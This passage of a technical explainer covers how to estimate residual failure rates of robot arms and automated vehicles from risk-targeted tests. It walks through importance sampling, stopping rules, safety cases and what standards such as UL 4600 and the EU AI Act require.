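After testing and repairs, the number of failures found is not enough to decide whether the robot arm can go into service. The team chose many of its tests because it expected them to fail, so the failure rate in testing is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in use. The team can correct for this if it knows how often each situation arises in use, but the corrected figure may be based on very few failures. The team also needs a limit on the remaining risk, which the main standards and EU laws leave the manufacturer to set.

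### From failures found to a failure rate

Suppose the worker's hand is behind the metal fixture in 1% of reaches, but the team spends half of its 1,000 runs there because the risk is high. The arm fails in 25 of those 500 runs and in one of the 500 runs that cover ordinary use. The raw failure rate is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%. To correct it, the team multiplies each situation's failure rate by its exposure and adds the results:

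0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0025

The arm would therefore fail in about 0.25% of reaches, roughly a tenth of the raw rate.

About four-fifths of this estimate comes from the one failure in ordinary use. The estimate would be 0.05% if that run had passed and 0.45% if one more ordinary run had failed. One failure in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.005% to 1.1%, and another 500 runs behind the fixture would hardly narrow this range. Neyman allocation would have put about 950 of the 1,000 runs in ordinary use.

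The same results are more informative about expected harm. If a failure behind the fixture loses 100 working days and an ordinary failure loses one, failures behind the fixture contribute 0.05 lost days per reach and ordinary failures about 0.002. Nearly all of the estimated harm is then based on 25 failures instead of one.

The correction also assumes that the runs behind the fixture resemble real reaches there. If a search algorithm steered those runs towards failure, the 5% is too high, and multiplying it by the exposure does not remove the error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that tests of selected scenarios can support an estimate of a self-driving car's overall risk only if testers know how often each type of scenario occurs and how conditions vary within it.

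### Importance sampling

The correction is a simple case of importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues used to estimate crash rates. In general,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes. The probability of the run's conditions xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in the tests. A run behind the fixture has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary run has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one ordinary failure counts as much as 99 failures behind the fixture. The estimate is (25 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/1,000, which is again about 0.25%.

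The estimate is right on average only if the tests have some chance of reaching every condition in which the system can fail. It varies little from one set of tests to the next when failures are common in the tests and have similar weights. The ideal test distribution would contain only failing runs, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But nobody can build that distribution without already knowing the failure rate.

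Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, show how much a good distribution can save. Let *r* be the variance of one run's weighted result divided by the square of the true failure rate. To get within a fraction ε of the true rate, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to run

N = r / (δε²)

tests. For random testing, *r* is about one divided by the failure rate. If a system fails once in 100,000 runs, 50 million random runs are enough to get within 20% of the true rate with 95% probability. A distribution that lowers *r* to 10 reduces this to 5,000.

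The saving disappears if the distribution almost never reaches some of the failures. Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple case. In a numerical version of it, a sensor's error follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the arm hits the worker if the error is above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720, nearly all of it from errors below −3. A team that knows only about the failures above 4 might centre its tests on 4. It would then draw an error below −3 about once in 800 billion runs, so its estimate would settle near 1 in 32,000, about 44 times too low. The results would also look consistent, so the calculated margin of error would not reveal the problem.

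The estimate is still right on average because that one run in 800 billion would have a weight of about half a billion, but no team will ever see that run.

A partial remedy is to draw some of the tests from ordinary use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a share α of its tests from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from ordinary use. No test's weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for an even split. In the sensor example, about 2,200 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of revealing the missed failures.

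Weighted results also need their own confidence limits, because the usual formulas assume that each run counts as 0 or 1, and a failure at the bench counts as 0.02 or 1.98. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit that allows for these weights. If the bench runs were random draws from an even mixture, the limit would be about 2.5% at 95% confidence, ten times the estimate. Three failures in 1,000 runs of ordinary use would give a limit of about 0.8%. Most of the difference comes from a penalty for small samples, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, the new limit approached the true failure rate faster than the usual one.

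### Trials with cars and robots

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a complete driving system. They simulated about two kilometres of a Californian highway with the tested car and five others whose simulated drivers imitated recorded traffic. Their method repeatedly selected the most dangerous runs and shifted the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles towards those seen in these runs. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing.

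An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the estimated number of events per 100,000 runs, with standard errors, for a car that steered by camera. Each estimate used 50,000 runs.

| Threshold (seconds) | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
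| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

Importance sampling gave the lower estimate at all four thresholds, but the estimates come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmations. Three of the gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap at 0.24 seconds is harder to attribute to chance. Importance sampling would produce this pattern if it had missed some kinds of dangerous event, but the figures do not prove that it did.

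Like Feng and colleagues' crash rate, these estimates depend on the traffic model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a later test that makes simulated drivers commit human errors and adjusts how often they make each one until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Matching the statistics bases the model on real crashes, but mostly on crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

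The evidence for collaborative robots is mixed. In *Uncertainty-aware Risk Assessment of Robotic Systems via Importance Sampling*, Baek, Huck and colleagues (2023) simulated a person approaching a robot arm, a person and a robot arm reaching for objects on the same conveyor belt, and a mobile robot in a warehouse. They added errors to the measured distance between human and robot and delayed the robot's safety response. Their method divided the possible errors and delays into a grid, used some of the runs to find the cells with dangerous results, and concentrated the remaining runs in those cells.

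The variance of the error was about 18% lower than with random sampling for the approaching person and about half as large in the warehouse, but almost three times as large at the conveyor belt. Dangerous combinations were common at the belt, and the first runs had underestimated their share of the grid. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, the method would need about three times as many runs as random sampling to be equally precise there. Huck's comparison of search methods also favoured random testing where danger was common.

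Two teams can also get different estimates for the same robot, because each draws its own random tests. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (Capito et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm that is very likely to give the same estimate each time, and applies it to the risk that a two-legged robot falls.

### When a search finds nothing

In tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planning software, the collision rate depended heavily on the search method. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck and added errors to the car's position as the truck perceived it. In 2,000 random runs, the truck never hit the car. They then trained two guided methods and ran each 300 times. Collisions occurred in 94.6% of the runs with adaptive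 stress testing and 3.1% of the runs with the other method, which learns to generate varied and fairly likely errors.

None of these percentages is the truck's crash rate on the road. The 2,000 clean runs support an upper limit of about 0.15% on the crash rate, but only for this manoeuvre and this model of sensor error. The other two percentages mainly measure how well each method creates collisions. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions the second method found.

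A team that had stopped after the random runs would have missed all of these collisions. A guided search can miss failures too. When Warner and colleagues changed one training setting of adaptive stress testing, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 96% to 3%. If the truck had been slightly safer, the badly tuned search might have found no collisions.

When a search finds no fault, the team cannot use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate, because the search does not draw its tests from real use. The team can instead update its belief that a fault exists, as in Stoelinga and Timmer's method, using the search's chance of finding such a fault. If that belief starts at 30%, finding nothing lowers it to about 4% when the search would find the fault nine times in ten, but only to about 23% when it would find it three times in ten. The team can estimate this chance by planting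 faults and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be harder to find.

### When can testing stop?

A stopping rule should depend on how much residual risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its example is an automatic brake that might stop the car for no reason, causing a rear-end collision.

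The engineers first choose a benchmark, such as how far human drivers travel between rear-end collisions, and use it to set the highest acceptable rate, *A*. They also choose α, the chance they will accept of passing a system that is worse than *A*. The car must then drive

distance = −ln(α) / A

without braking for no reason. If *A* is one event per million kilometres and α is 5%, the distance is about three million kilometres, which is the rule of three again.

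If the car brakes wrongly after two million kilometres, it has failed the test. Depending on how severe the event could be, the engineers must modify the system and start a new test. A test planned from the start to allow one event would take about 4.7 million kilometres, but the engineers cannot switch to it after seeing an event and keep driving. Allowing that switch would raise the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%.

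Testers can shorten the test by taking into account that most wrong braking does no harm. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in one case in ten, its driver fails to react in time in one in five of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Only one wrong braking in 100 then causes an injury. If *A* is a limit on injuries, the acceptable rate of wrong braking is 100 times *A*, and the test can be a hundredth as long. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road tests and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

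Under other rules, testing stops when it no longer reveals much. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes stopping simulated tests when recent runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, and the confidence interval for the failure rate is narrow. This can avoid wasted runs, but it does not show that the system is safe. An interval from 4.0% to 4.2% is narrow, but a robot that injured people that often would be unacceptable. Zhao and colleagues also point out that even covering every scenario on a list does not establish the level of residual risk.

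If the tests run in a simulator, the team must also allow for the simulator's errors. In an example with invented figures, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 road tests with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the results give only about 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%, and the simulator meets the 95% target only after the engineers improve it. The check is weakest for rare failures, because a small sample of road tests will usually contain none, and neither will tests in a simulator where failures are rarer than on the road.

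### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines evidence that does not fit into one calculation. Herd and colleagues describe safety cases in current industrial practice as using numerical arguments for some components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

For the bench, the main claim might be that the arm will cause no more than a stated number of injuries per million reaches. The supporting claims would be that the team looked for hazards in several ways, repaired the failures it found, measured the remaining failure rate in conditions like those of real use, and will notice if those conditions change. Risk-driven tests mainly support the claim about finding and repairing failures. The claim about the failure rate needs support from a separate set of ordinary runs or from properly weighted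 results. The case should also record the evidence against it, such as the single ordinary failure that accounts for most of the 0.25% estimate.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies that develop driving systems, found that the companies all combined several criteria to decide when they had tested enough, drawing on requirements, performance measures, benchmarks and engineering judgement. One participant used a graphical notation to lay out safety cases but still found it hard to say what "safe enough" meant.

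### What do the rules require?

The table compares two international documents, a US standard, and two EU laws. The standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator, or contract requires them.

| Rule | Risk ranking | Testing | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on testing AI | Testers use risk to choose tests | Yes | Sets no level |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Relies on the vehicle's hazard analysis | Yes, against safety requirements for the AI | Developers must argue that it is not unreasonable |
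| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Developers must identify hazards and evaluate their risks | Yes, but it prescribes no particular set of tests | Developers must justify their own limit in a safety case |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers must estimate severity and probability, but need not rank tests | Test results form part of the evidence of compliance | Manufacturers must reduce it and warn users about what remains |
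| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers must estimate and evaluate risks, but need not rank tests | Yes, against measures and probability thresholds set in advance | Providers must judge it acceptable for each hazard and overall |

None of the five sources gives a maximum failure rate that would count as safe enough. Article 9 does require the provider to set its thresholds before testing, so a team could not measure a failure rate of 0.25% and then choose 0.3% as its limit.

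The two EU laws do not yet impose these duties. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and an older directive covers machinery until then. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Civil aviation sets numerical limits on failure rates. Pai cites a limit of one failure per 1,000 flight hours for minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. For conventional software, however, aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities and requires a more rigorous development process as severity rises. Pai expects regulators to require both the process and a numerical limit for learned components. By the rule of three, about 3,000 flight hours without a failure would support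 the limit for minor effects, and about three billion would support the far stricter limit for catastrophic failures.
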